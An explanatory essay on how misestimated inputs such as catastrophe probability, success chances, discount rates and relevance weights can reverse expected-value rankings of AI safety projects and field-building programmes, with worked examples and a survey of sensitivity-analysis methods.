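# How fragile expected-value rankings of AI safety interventions are to misestimated inputs

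## How expected-value models rank AI safety work

AI safety is the work of preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, including catastrophes that kill a large part of humanity. The projects competing for funding are as different as inspecting the inner workings of AI systems, campaigning for a law and training young researchers. An expected-value model puts them on a common scale. Someone estimates how likely a catastrophe is, how much of that risk a project addresses and how likely the project is to work, then multiplies the estimates and divides by the project's cost. In principle, the projects with the highest results get funded first.

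The numbers that go into the calculation are called inputs, and the result is the project's score, the model's estimate of its expected value per dollar. Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A one-in-a-thousand chance of averting 1,000 deaths has the same expected value as averting one death for certain, so a project that will almost surely achieve nothing can top a ranking.

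The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, commissioned models of this kind to compare programmes that bring people into the field, and the research group Rethink Priorities built one that compares AI work with other causes. Other modellers estimate only the size of the danger. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) define risk as the product of how often a dangerous chain of events begins, how likely it is to run to its end, and how much harm follows. For cyberattacks, they estimate the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that each necessary tactic succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. They first make these estimates for attackers with little or no AI, then ask experts how much each number would change if the attackers had an AI system with a given test score. The experts give a most likely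 value and a range for each number, and a computer repeatedly draws random values from the ranges to produce a spread of possible damages.

Murray and colleagues rely on experts because there is very little data on harm that AI has caused. They acknowledge that this shortage also makes it hard to check the finished models against events. Anyone who ranks AI safety projects faces both problems.

### Three illustrative projects

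The example below is invented, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. In this example, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%, and three projects cost $10 million each.

| Project | Share of the risk it addresses | Chance of success | Expected cut in the chance of catastrophe | Score (cut per $1 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.1% | 0.00004 | 4 in a million |
| B | 20% | 0.15% | 0.00003 | 3 in a million |
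| C | 5% | 0.2% | 0.00001 | 1 in a million |

Project A has a one in a thousand chance of success. If it succeeds, it removes 40% of a 10% risk, lowering the chance of catastrophe to 6%. Otherwise, the chance stays at 10%. The average reduction is therefore 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.001, or 0.00004. Doing the same multiplication for B and C gives A, B and C scores in the ratio 4 to 3 to 1. C is the most likely to succeed but ranks last because it addresses so little of the risk. The calculation leaves out, among other things, partial success, overlap between projects and the possibility that a project makes matters worse.

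The ratio is enough for a funder who has to pick one of the three, but one who could also spend the money elsewhere needs a funding bar, the value per dollar of the best use of the money outside the list. Comparing the three with that bar requires a common unit, such as deaths averted. Suppose that a catastrophe would kill 800 million people, about a tenth of humanity. A then averts 32,000 deaths in expectation, at roughly $310 each. The cost per death averted is about $420 for B and $1,250 for C. If the best outside use of the money averts a death for $1,000, only A and B clear the bar.

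### Wrong scores, wrong orders and costly decisions

A model like this can misestimate projects' scores and still rank them correctly. A rank reversal occurs when the estimated order of two projects is the opposite of their true order. Regret is the value a funder loses by choosing an option other than the one that is actually best, and it can be small even when the model gets the order wrong.

Regret here depends on expected values calculated from correct inputs, not on luck. If A gets the money and fails, as it would 999 times in a thousand, the funder may still have chosen correctly. Since the catastrophe will either happen or not, it is fair to ask what a "correct" probability of it could be. The simplest reading is the probability someone would reach after weighing all the available evidence well.

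Only one input is wrong in each row of the next table. The funder can afford one project and relies on the model, so it funds A.

| Correct value of the input | Scores | Order | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe is 1%, not 10% | All three are ten times too high | Right | None |
| A's chance of success is 0.07%, not 0.1% | A's is 43% too high | B should be first | 2 in a million, or 7% of what B offers |
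| A's chance of success is 0.01%, not 0.1% | A's is ten times too high | A should be last | 26 in a million, or 87% of what B offers |
| C's chance of success is 0.7%, not 0.2% | C's is 3.5 times too low | C should be second | None |

In the first row, every score is off by a factor of ten, but the funder loses nothing. The second and third rows both wrongly rank B ahead of A, yet the loss in one is thirteen times the loss in the other. The last row wrongly ranks B ahead of C, which doesn't matter to a funder buying only one project. A funder with $20 million, however, would buy A and B, pass over C, and lose 5 in a million.

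The zero in the first row also depends on what else the money could do. If the chance of catastrophe is 1%, A averts a death for about $3,100. If the funder could avert a death elsewhere for $1,000, it should have funded none of the three projects, because the $10 million would have averted 10,000 deaths elsewhere and averts only 3,200 through A. So if all the scores are ten times too high, A can still rank first without being worth funding.

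### How well anyone knows the chance of catastrophe

Large surveys cover only one input in the example, the chance of catastrophe. The newest expert figures are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a survey from May and June 2026. The institute asked a standing panel of AI experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. It also asked the question under two assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. In the slow case, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid case, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. A few months later, the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) asked four leading AI models a similar question. All figures below are medians.

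| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models, no assumption about progress | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The 10% in the three-project example is the experts' median for the whole century in a world of rapid progress. Someone who expects slow progress could use the same panel's 2% instead, which would divide every score by five. The AI models' answers for 2050 varied by the same factor, from 1.5% to 7.5%. Individual estimates can differ even more. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of human extinction within the next few decades at 25%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. That is more than ten times the experts' median for 2050, even though extinction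 is a worse outcome than the one the experts were estimating.

At first sight, another survey from 2026 gives far higher estimates than 0.3% by 2030. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a one-in-five chance that, within five years, AI gains dangerous weapons capabilities or causes mass harm that could kill millions. According to the University of Queensland (2026), the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome in that period above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks if nobody acts to reduce them.

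Much of the gap comes from different definitions of catastrophe. The Queensland survey defined it as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. A tenth of humanity is some 800 times as many deaths, and an event could meet the financial criterion without killing anyone. The other panel's experts also give high odds when the threshold is low. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that their median estimate was a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, said 70%, and the general public said 35%.

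In an expected-value model, the probability and the stakes have to describe the same event. If a modeler multiplies a 20% chance from a survey about a million deaths by 800 million deaths, every score comes out more than sixty times as high as it would with the experts' 0.3%, even if no forecaster in either survey made a mistake.

With the definition fixed, a real disagreement remains, and past accuracy gives a funder little basis for deciding whose forecast for 2100 to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scored the short-run questions from a 2022 contest. Superforecasters and experts in the relevant fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference small enough to be chance. Superforecasters and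 experts both did much better than educated members of the public, but not better than simple algorithms.

The other inputs are harder to estimate. No one can estimate a success rate of 0.1% from experience, because nobody has a record of enough comparable projects. Even 20,000 projects like A would produce only about 20 successes, and 20,000 like B about 30, with random variation of about five either way. Yet the ranking depends on differences of this size. If B's success rate were 0.2% instead of 0.15%, its expected value would equal A's.

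### Errors that run in the same direction

Errors of this size would distort the score less if they were independent, because some estimates would be too high and others too low, and multiplying them would partly cancel the errors. If each of A's three probabilities is half what it should be, the score is too low by a factor of eight. If two are half and one is double, it is too low by a factor of two. A panel's median works in a similar way, since one member's excess caution offsets another's alarm, but it doesn't help when everyone errs in the same direction.

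Recent forecasts of AI progress suggest that the inputs to expected-value models can be misestimated. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions by several groups, along with Todd's own. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it by less. Only AI company leaders had mostly overestimated it, and only slightly.

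Some forecasts were far too conservative. In August 2025 Todd, who was more bullish than most, forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard math problems, by the end of 2026. AI systems reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed that by July. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open math problem of the rank of the Millennium problems, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. AI seems to have solved such a problem in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of that happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

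Todd's explanation of these misses helps show why many people reasoning from the same charts could make them too. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether a recent speed-up in AI progress would last. Todd's forecasts often split the difference between the faster trend and the slower one, but the faster trend held. Todd also misjudged how test scores grow. On a steady exponential path, a score of 10% is followed by 20%, not 12%. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, language models had also surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023.

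Some forecasts were accurate, however, and others expected too much progress. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared a set of forecasts for 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath, the test on which Todd went badly wrong, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skill, the median was 20 percentage points too low. AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025, described an unusually fast run-up to superhuman AI. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of its pace, a figure they raised to 75% in July 2026. Todd also notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on economic output or employment so far. The misses are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because scores on different tests tend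 to rise together, and five missed tests may reflect one misjudged trend.

These are all forecasts of what AI can do, but a safety model needs the chance of catastrophe, which the expert panel's conditional answers link to the pace of progress. If the experts still expect progress to be slower than it will be, those answers imply that their overall risk figures are too low, and the table of medians gives a rough idea of how much. Moving from the unconditional forecast to the one that assumes rapid progress doubles the risk by 2100, from 5% to 10%, and roughly triples it by 2030. That is a serious error in a score, though smaller than the gap between the panel and Amodei. Underestimating the pace of progress would also affect the model's other inputs. A project that needs ten years to produce results is less likely to succeed if dangerous systems arrive in five, while one that is ready next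 year may be unaffected.

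## Which input errors can change the order

A wrong chance of catastrophe (P) distorts every score in the three-project example, but it cannot change their order. Dividing A's score by B's gives

(P × 40% × 0.1% ÷ $10 million) ÷ (P × 20% × 0.15% ÷ $10 million) = 4/3

P multiplies all three scores equally, so an error in P can't change their order. With P at 10%, A, B and C score 4, 3 and 1 in a million. With the expert panel's overall median of 5%, they score 2, 1.5 and 0.5 in a million, and with the 2% estimate that assumes slow progress, they score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 in a million. In each case, A's score is a third higher than B's and four times C's.

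An input is shared if it multiplies the score of every option compared. P is shared, so two people who disagree about it by a factor of ten can still agree on which of these projects to fund first. Each project has its own cost, even though all three cost $10 million. If A overruns its budget, only A's score falls.

### Switching values

An error in an input specific to one project carries over in full to the comparison between projects. A's estimated score is 4 and B's is 3, so A falls behind B if its true score is below 75% of the estimate, whichever of A's inputs caused the error. An input's switching value is the value at which the preferred option changes. The table gives the switching values between A and B when only one input is changed at a time.

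| Input | Estimate | Value at which A and B tie |
|---|---|---|
| A's chance of success | 0.1% | 0.075% |
| A's share of the risk | 40% | 30% |
| A's cost | $10 million | $13.3 million |
| B's chance of success | 0.15% | 0.2% |
| B's share of the risk | 20% | 26.7% |
| B's cost | $10 million | $7.5 million |
| Chance of catastrophe | 10% | None |

Each figure holds only if everything else in the model is right, which makes the ranking look more robust than it is. If A's score is about 15% too high and B's is too low by the same factor, the two projects are almost tied, even though neither error would matter much alone.

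HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising public spending, tells officials to calculate switching values for at least their preferred option. It suggests asking what value would make that option less attractive than another on the shortlist, and what value would make its costs exceed its benefits.

A switching value shows how far an input must move to change the decision, but not how likely the input is to lie past that point. A's chance of success would have to fall from 0.1% to 0.075%, a difference too small to detect from anyone's track record. Whether better evidence is worth paying for depends on the value of information, which is the expected gain from learning an input before deciding.

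### When a shared input stops cancelling

P cancels only if it multiplies everything the funder is comparing, and it usually doesn't multiply a funding bar. With the earlier bar of $1,000 per death averted and 800 million deaths in a catastrophe, A qualifies when P is at least 3.1%, B at 4.2%, and C at 12.5%. The funder should therefore reject all three projects at the experts' 2%, and accept A and B at their 5%. The number of deaths matters in the same way. At a P of 10%, A meets the bar only if a catastrophe would kill at least 250 million people. If the alternative is another AI safety project whose value depends on the same P and death toll, both inputs cancel again.

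P also doesn't cancel when a project has a benefit that doesn't depend on it. When P is 10%, A averts 32,000 deaths in expectation and B averts 24,000. Suppose B prepares hospitals for engineered diseases, which would also avert 5,000 deaths from natural ones. B's total rises to 29,000, still less than A's. But when P is 5%, A averts 16,000 deaths and B averts 17,000. P now has a switching value of 6.25%, because it multiplies all of A's benefit but only part of B's. The more the projects' aims differ, the more of these separate terms a model will contain. HM Treasury restricts its summary measures of value to options that serve the same objectives, but a funder choosing among AI safety, global health and animal welfare can't follow that restriction.

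Even within AI safety, a single "chance of catastrophe" may combine several inputs. Suppose A reduces only the risk of AI systems escaping human control, which accounts for 4 of the 10 percentage points of risk, and B reduces only the risk of people using AI to make biological weapons, which accounts for 2. If the true risk from loss of control is 2 points, the total is 8%. A funder who learned only the new total would cut all the scores by a fifth and keep A first. But A's score should fall by half, to 2 in a million, which puts it below B's unchanged score of 3 in a million.

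The pace of AI progress can reverse a ranking in a similar way. Suppose that rapid progress would halve A's chance of success, because A is slow to produce results, but leave B's unchanged. Raising P from the experts' overall 5% to the 10% they gave for rapid progress doubles B's score from 1.5 to 3 in a million. A's score stays at 2 in a million because the higher risk and the lower chance of success offset each other. Changing only P would miss the reversal, because it would double both scores and leave A ahead.

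Rethink Priorities' 2023 model for comparing AI work with global health and animal welfare represents each uncertain input by a range of possible values and draws a value from each range independently. Rethink Priorities acknowledged that some inputs probably rise and fall together, and that the correlations it left out could reverse the model's comparisons. It wasn't sure that any particular correlation was critical, so its warning means that the model's order could be wrong, but isn't evidence that it is.

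### How often errors put two projects in the wrong order

We can calculate the chance of a rank reversal under some simplifying assumptions. Suppose one project is truly R times as good per dollar as another, and each estimated score is the true score multiplied by a random error. The errors are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a normal distribution, so an estimate is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. Lognormal errors suit scores that come from multiplying uncertain inputs, because taking logarithms turns multiplied errors into added ones.

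The log standard deviation, s, is the typical size of the errors on the logarithmic scale. If the typical error is a factor of ten, s is ln 10, or about 2.3, and roughly two-thirds of estimates fall between a tenth of the true value and ten times the true value. The correlation, r, measures how closely the two projects' errors move together. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both scores are always wrong by the same factor.

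The logarithm of the ratio between the two estimates equals ln R plus the better project's log error minus the other's. Each error has a variance of s², so the difference between them has a variance of 2s²(1 − r). The order reverses when this difference is below −ln R, which happens with probability

Φ(−ln R / (s√(2(1 − r))))

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. The table gives the result for several true ratios, starting with the 4/3 that separates A from B.

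| True ratio R | Factor-of-ten errors, r = 0 | Factor-of-ten errors, r = 0.9 | Factor-of-two errors, r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/3 | 46% | 39% | 38% |
| 2 | 42% | 25% | 24% |
| 10 | 24% | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 8% | Below 0.001% | Below 0.001% |

When a model's estimates for two projects have independent errors of a factor of ten, it does only slightly better than a coin toss at ranking them if one is twice as good as the other. It does much better if one is a hundred times as good, but still ranks them in the wrong order about one time in twelve. Smaller errors in the inputs can combine to produce errors this large. If three unrelated inputs are each typically off by a factor of 3.8, their product is typically off by a factor of ten.

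The last two columns are nearly the same because shared errors cancel. When r is 0.9, inputs common to both projects could account for 90% of the variance in each score's log error. The remaining 10% comes from errors of about a factor of two in each project's own inputs, and only these can affect the order. A model that is useless for estimating deaths averted can therefore still be fairly good at ranking projects that differ tenfold.

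A computer simulation has to preserve this correlation. *Does the use of pre-calculated uncertainty values change the conclusions* makes this point about life cycle assessment, which compares the environmental effects of products. If two products depend on the same input from the same facility, a simulation should in principle use the same randomly drawn value for both. For AI safety projects, that means drawing P once in each run and applying it to every project. Drawing it separately for each project would treat a shared error as unrelated errors. If shared inputs accounted for the whole correlation of 0.9, this mistake would raise the apparent chance of reversal for a twofold difference from 25% to 42%.

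Error bars on a chart can make a ranking look more fragile than it is. In health economics, *Handling uncertainty in economic evaluation* criticizes league tables that rank treatments by a single best estimate of the cost of a year of healthy life. Its example plots seven treatments with error bars wide enough to permit a completely different order. That is a fair objection to printing a ranking without any uncertainty, but overlapping bars don't show how much of the error the treatments share. *Stochastic league tables* (2001) proposed giving decision-makers the probability that each treatment belongs in the best mix for a given budget. A simulation can calculate that probability while accounting for correlations between the treatments' errors.

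The formula requires the true ratio, which a funder doesn't know. An estimated ratio of 100 may come from a true ratio of 100, or from a true ratio of 2 and a large error. To judge which is more likely, the funder needs some prior idea of how much projects differ.

### Projects that may also do harm

A score calculated by multiplying positive numbers is always positive, even if the safety work makes a catastrophe more likely. In *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, Schmied (2026) writes that a badly designed law can make things worse, activism can turn people against the cause, and weak research can create a false sense of security. Technical work can also speed up AI capabilities, directly or by bringing talent, money and attention into the field. Schmied notes that people once raised this worry about training models on human feedback, and now raise it about research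 into models' inner workings and about tests of their abilities. Safety activity also contributed, to varying degrees, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

When a score subtracts harm from benefit, a small percentage error in either estimate can cause a much larger percentage error in the net value. If a project's estimated benefit is 5 and its estimated harm is 4, its estimated net value is 1. If the true harm is 25% higher than estimated, or the true benefit is 20% lower, the project is worth nothing. In general, the percentage error in net value equals the percentage error in harm multiplied by the ratio of harm to net value. That ratio is 4 here, so a 10% error in the harm estimate changes the net value by 40%.

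Subtracting a harm also makes the order of projects more fragile. Suppose project A's score of 4 in a million is a benefit of 20 minus a harm of 16, and project B scores 3 and does no harm. A loses its lead if the harm is 17, only about 6% more than the estimate. If A did no harm, its score would have to fall by 25% before it lost the lead. An error in P would still cancel if P multiplied both the benefit and the harm. An error in how much safety research speeds up AI would not cancel, because it would change only A's score.

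Some people in the field think the balance between benefit and harm is very close. Schmied quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who puts the odds of doing good at worse than 51 to 49 and still considers AI safety a high-impact cause. If good and bad outcomes were equally large, odds of 51 to 49 would give an expected value equal to 2% of that size, and an error of one percentage point could reduce it to zero. Schmied's own loosely held estimate is a 60% chance that AI safety work so far has done more good than harm. Under the same assumption, it would take an error of ten percentage points to reduce the expected value to zero.

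But the sign of the expected value also depends on how large the outcomes are. A project with a 40% chance of doing 2 units of good and a 60% chance of doing 1 unit of harm has a positive expected value, although it will probably do harm. The Rethink Priorities model has placeholder values for a large project against AI misalignment, the danger that AI systems pursue goals their makers didn't intend. These values give the project a 97.3% chance of no effect. If it does have an effect, there is a 70% chance that it lowers the risk of extinction and a 30% chance that it backfires and raises the risk. A backfire raises the risk by 30% as much as a success lowers it, so the chance of a backfire would have to exceed about 77% before the expected value turned negative. If a backfire did as much harm as a success did good, that threshold would fall to 50%. An analyst who examines only the chance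 of a backfire and accepts a default for its size may overlook the input that determines the sign.

When Rethink Priorities allowed for a long human future, the average of 150,000 simulated outcomes could be positive in one run and negative in the next. It stabilized only after billions of simulations. The sign changed because there were too few random draws, which isn't evidence that the true expected value is close to zero. Someone who ran the model once could therefore report the wrong sign even if every input was correct.

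The harm a project does may also depend on what other people do. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, a forum essay, argues that without regulation only cautious companies would adopt new safety measures. They would slow down, reckless companies would overtake them, and the chance of catastrophe (the "P(doom)" of the title) would rise. With regulation, the same research would slow every company down and make catastrophe less likely. If this is right, the value of a technical project depends on whether a policy project succeeds, so a funder has to compare combinations of projects instead of giving each project a fixed score.

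The argument depends on safety measures slowing cautious companies enough to matter, which the essay describes as perhaps its weakest premise. The essay also notes that the leading companies have similar capabilities despite their different attitudes to safety. Even the most reckless company might adopt some of the research, and with better methods, safety checks might require few resources.

*Quotes*, a compilation of remarks on how safety work can backfire, includes a passage describing how this could happen even without a reckless company. Leaders are unlikely to release an AI system while it has problems they can see, so solving those problems may bring the release forward and leave less time for problems that nobody in charge has noticed. A model that counts solved problems as pure benefit would then give the wrong sign to some successful research. None of these arguments comes with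 a measured effect, so the harm term is at least as hard to estimate as the benefit.

### A test on field-building programmes

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety commissioned models that score real field-building programmes, which draw people into AI safety research. The models show the scores at several stages of the calculation, so they are useful for seeing how a ranking responds to its inputs. They are dated as a guide to what to fund now. One of the courses they score had already closed when the results came out, and the argument for favouring early research rested on how small the field was. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* describes a field that barely existed before 2017 and whose research now appears regularly at major AI conferences.

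The models measure benefit in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is 2,000 hours of work by a research scientist of average ability, at the peak of their productivity, done now and on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them). An hour of a professor's time counts as ten hours of a scientist's, and an hour of an engineer's or doctoral student's time counts as a tenth of a scientist's hour. For each participant, the models multiply the hours worked by weights for type of researcher, ability, relevance and productivity, by the chance that the participant is still in AI, and by a discount for later work, then add up the results over 60 years. The benefit of a programme is the total with the programme minus the total without it.

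This calculation measures research instead of risk, so it doesn't include P. P is a shared input and would have cancelled anyway, but without it the results can't be compared with a funding bar set in deaths averted. The calculation also assigns no value to work by politicians and lobbyists.

The table combines the results of *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) and *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*. The second-to-last column gives the scores before the final adjustments for productivity, people leaving the field, and discounting. NeurIPS is a leading AI conference. A trojan is a hidden behaviour that someone has planted in an AI model.

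| Programme | Cost | Research years gained | Years per $1 million before final adjustments | Years per $1 million, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS social event | $5,200 | 150 | 394,000 | 29,000 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 47,000 | 3,300 |
| Trojan-detection prize | $65,000 | 26 | 5,500 | 390 |
| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 18,000 | 340 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 2,800 | 140 |
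| Undergraduate summer course | $330,000 | 6.4 | 1,000 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship for high school students | $9 million | 43 | 340 | 4.7 |

The final scores run from 4.7 to 29,000, a ratio of more than 6,000 to 1. If these were the true values, independent errors of a factor of ten would put the Atlas Fellowship ahead of the social event only about 0.4% of the time. The same errors would reverse the order of the prize and the stipends 48% of the time. The fellowship's score also leaves out its aims beyond AI safety research.

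For the three professional programmes, the final adjustments act almost exactly like a shared input, cutting each score about 14-fold and keeping the order. All three programmes try to influence working researchers straight away, so discounting later research affects them almost equally. The adjustment for type of researcher is much less even. It more than doubles the scores of the social event and the workshop, because many professors attended, and cuts the prize's score by more than half, because many of its entrants were engineers. This increases the social event's lead over the prize from 19-fold to 112-fold.

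The final adjustments lower the scores of student programmes more than those of programmes for professionals, because students do most of their research years later. They divide the score of the student group, which includes doctoral students, by about 20, those of the stipends and the summer course by about 50, and that of the Atlas Fellowship by about 70. The order of these four stays the same, but the stipends fall slightly behind the prize, which is for professionals, after scoring more than three times as high before the adjustments.

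### The discount rate and the relevance weights

The research discount rate is how much less a year of research is worth if it starts a year later. The models use 20%, on the grounds that new research areas often grow exponentially, so an early researcher can influence many later ones. The evaluations also list 30% as a plausible rate, especially if powerful AI arrives soon. Others would argue that the most useful safety research has to wait for more advanced systems, which could make later work more valuable and the discount rate negative.

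A third-year undergraduate is about eight years from finishing a doctorate. At a 20% discount rate, one research year now is worth six research years then. If research instead becomes 20% more valuable with each year of waiting, one year now is worth only 0.23 of a year then. The value of the student's later research relative to present research differs about 26-fold between these two assumptions, which is several times the gap between many programmes next to each other in the ranking.

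Higher discount rates therefore favour professional programmes over student programmes. At very low rates, the undergraduate stipends rank above every other programme, including the social event. The three professional programmes stay in the same order at every rate. Among the student programmes, the student group ranks first at very high rates and joint last at very low ones, because its older members start research sooner.

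The discount rate also affects how the stipends compare with paying researchers directly. According to the evaluations, funding a talented scientist to study trojans for one year produces an estimated 170 quality-adjusted years per $1 million, half as many as the stipends. Raising the discount rate from 20% to 30% would cut the value of research done eight years from now by a further factor of three. By this rough estimate, the stipends would rank below funding the scientist, whose work begins immediately.

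The relevance weights are harder to defend than the discount rate. They give the value of an hour of research on each topic relative to an hour on adversarial robustness. According to the robustness sections of both evaluations, switching between two plausible views of these weights could change a programme's estimated impact by about three orders of magnitude, and by more for the professional programmes. In the models, moving every participant from a worthless topic to one with a weight of 10 is as good as moving one in a hundred to a topic with a weight of 1,000.

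An error in one topic's weight can change the order, although an error that multiplies every topic's weight by the same number cancels out. Trojans have a weight of 10 in the models, and the workshop scores about 8.5 times as high as the trojan-detection prize. If the benefit rises in proportion to the weight, a weight of about 85 would bring the prize level with the workshop. That change is less than one order of magnitude, well inside the evaluations' plausible range. The evaluations also include a hypothetical prize that costs $15,000 less and deals with AI systems' aversion to power, which has a weight of 100. This prize scores 9,900 years per $1 million, more than the workshop.

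The relevance weights also enter the models through a difference between two nearly equal numbers. The average relevance of research by the trojan-detection prize's scientists, professors and doctoral students is 5.05 before the prize and 5.15 afterwards, because the prize shifts a little of their work towards trojans. The lasting benefit comes from this gap of 0.1, so if the second figure were 1% too high, correcting it would remove about half of that benefit. The figures came from asking people in the field what participants worked on and how the programme might have influenced them. The professional evaluation calls this "not a robust method" and recommends comparing participants' research records before and after the programme with those of similar people who didn't take part.

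The evaluations also changed some less disputed inputs, such as wages and the number of researchers behind each prize entry, mostly by less than a factor of two. The student scores were surprisingly stable on a logarithmic scale. Only one change, a different weighting of scientists against other researchers, moved any of them by half an order of magnitude (a factor of 3.2) or more, and it affected the student group. But the stipends score only 2.4 times as high as the student group, so a change that looks small on a logarithmic scale could still reverse their order.

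Of the professional programmes, the social event was the most sensitive to these changes, even though its score is almost nine times the next highest. Fixed costs take up about half of its budget, leaving only $2,600 for costs that grow with the number of guests. Higher labour costs can use up that money, so the event can't host any guests and its score falls from 29,000 to zero.

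## How to measure which inputs a decision depends on

Sensitivity analysis means varying a model's inputs to see how its results change. The simplest kind, which the field-building evaluations used, is to change an input and recalculate the scores. Monte Carlo simulation, variance-based indices and value of information require more from the modeller and reveal more, but only value of information directly measures whether an input matters to the decision.

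### Changing one input at a time

A one-at-a-time test needs a low and a high value for each input. The modeller tries both values of one input while keeping every other input at its best estimate, and records the score each time. A tornado diagram shows the results as horizontal bars, one for each input, with the longest at the top.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe (P), A's share of the risk and A's chance of success could each be half or twice the estimate. Changing any one of them moves A's score from 4 in a million to 2 or 8, so the diagram has three equal bars. The score can range more widely than the bars show, from 0.5 if all three inputs are half their estimates to 32 if all three are double.

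The tests miss these extremes because multiplied inputs interact, so the effect of changing one depends on the values of the others. Doubling P alone adds 4 to A's score, and so does doubling A's chance of success alone. Doubling both adds 12, which is 4 more than the sum of the separate effects. If a model only multiplies its inputs, a modeller can calculate the effect of any combination of changes by multiplying together the factors by which each change alone multiplies the score. This method doesn't work if the model also subtracts a harm or adds a second benefit.

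The problem gets worse as the number of inputs grows. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) represents all possible combinations of inputs as a cube with one dimension per input. One-at-a-time tests start at the centre and move straight towards the faces, so they never get near the corners, where several inputs are far from their estimates at once. Every point they test lies inside a sphere that just touches the faces. That sphere fills about half the cube with three inputs, but only about 0.25% of it with ten.

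Saltelli and colleagues also reviewed 280 highly cited papers from many fields. About a third relied on one-at-a-time sensitivity tests, which are adequate only for linear models, but fewer than a tenth of the models were clearly linear. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026) reviewed 131 articles on valuing the flexibility to delay or change an investment, and found that most still used simple one-at-a-time tests or no sensitivity analysis.

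A tornado diagram of A's score can also mislead a funder, because P's bar is as long as the bar for A's chance of success, even though P can't change the order of the projects. A chart of A's lead over B would be more useful. Halving or doubling P changes that lead from 1 to 0.5 or 2, so A stays ahead. Halving or doubling A's chance of success changes the lead to −1 or 5, so this input can reverse the order.

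### Monte Carlo simulation

Monte Carlo simulation, the method behind the Rethink Priorities model, varies all the inputs together. It draws each one at random from a probability distribution, recalculates the scores, and repeats this thousands of times. This gives a spread of scores for each project and the share of runs in which each comes first. The simulation accounts for interactions between inputs automatically, but for correlations only if the modeller specifies them.

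Suppose A's chance of success is equally likely to be 0.04% or 0.16%. The average is still 0.1%, so A's expected score is still 4 in a million. In half of the runs, A scores 1.6 in a million and B comes first with 3. In the other half, A comes first with 6.4.

A has the higher expected value even though it comes first in only 50% of runs, because it leads by 3.4 when it is ahead and trails by 1.4 when it is behind. With the same margins, it would still have the higher expected value if it came first in 30% of runs. The share of first places measures how uncertain the order is, but not how much value would be lost by choosing the wrong intervention or which input caused the uncertainty.

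The results depend on the input ranges the modeller chooses. Saltelli and colleagues note that an honest simulation may produce an inconveniently wide spread of results, such as from large losses to large gains. Modellers may then narrow the input ranges until the output looks more acceptable.

### Variance-based indices

Variance-based methods divide the uncertainty in a score among the inputs. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The first-order Sobol index of an input Xᵢ is the share of the score's variance that Xᵢ explains by itself:

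Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

Here Y is the score, and E[Y | Xᵢ] is its average when Xᵢ is fixed and the other inputs vary. An index of 0.7 means that learning Xᵢ would reduce the variance by 70% on average. The total index adds every interaction that involves Xᵢ:

Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all inputs except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y)

This is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if someone knew every input except Xᵢ. The gap between the two indices shows how much Xᵢ interacts with other inputs.

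To apply this to A, suppose P is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, and A's chance of success is 0.04% or 0.16%, as before. The two are independent, and every other input is certain. A's score can then be 0.16, 0.64, 3.04 or 12.16 in a million, with an average of 4. The indices are as follows.

| Input | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe (P) | 55% | 75% |
| A's chance of success | 25% | 45% |

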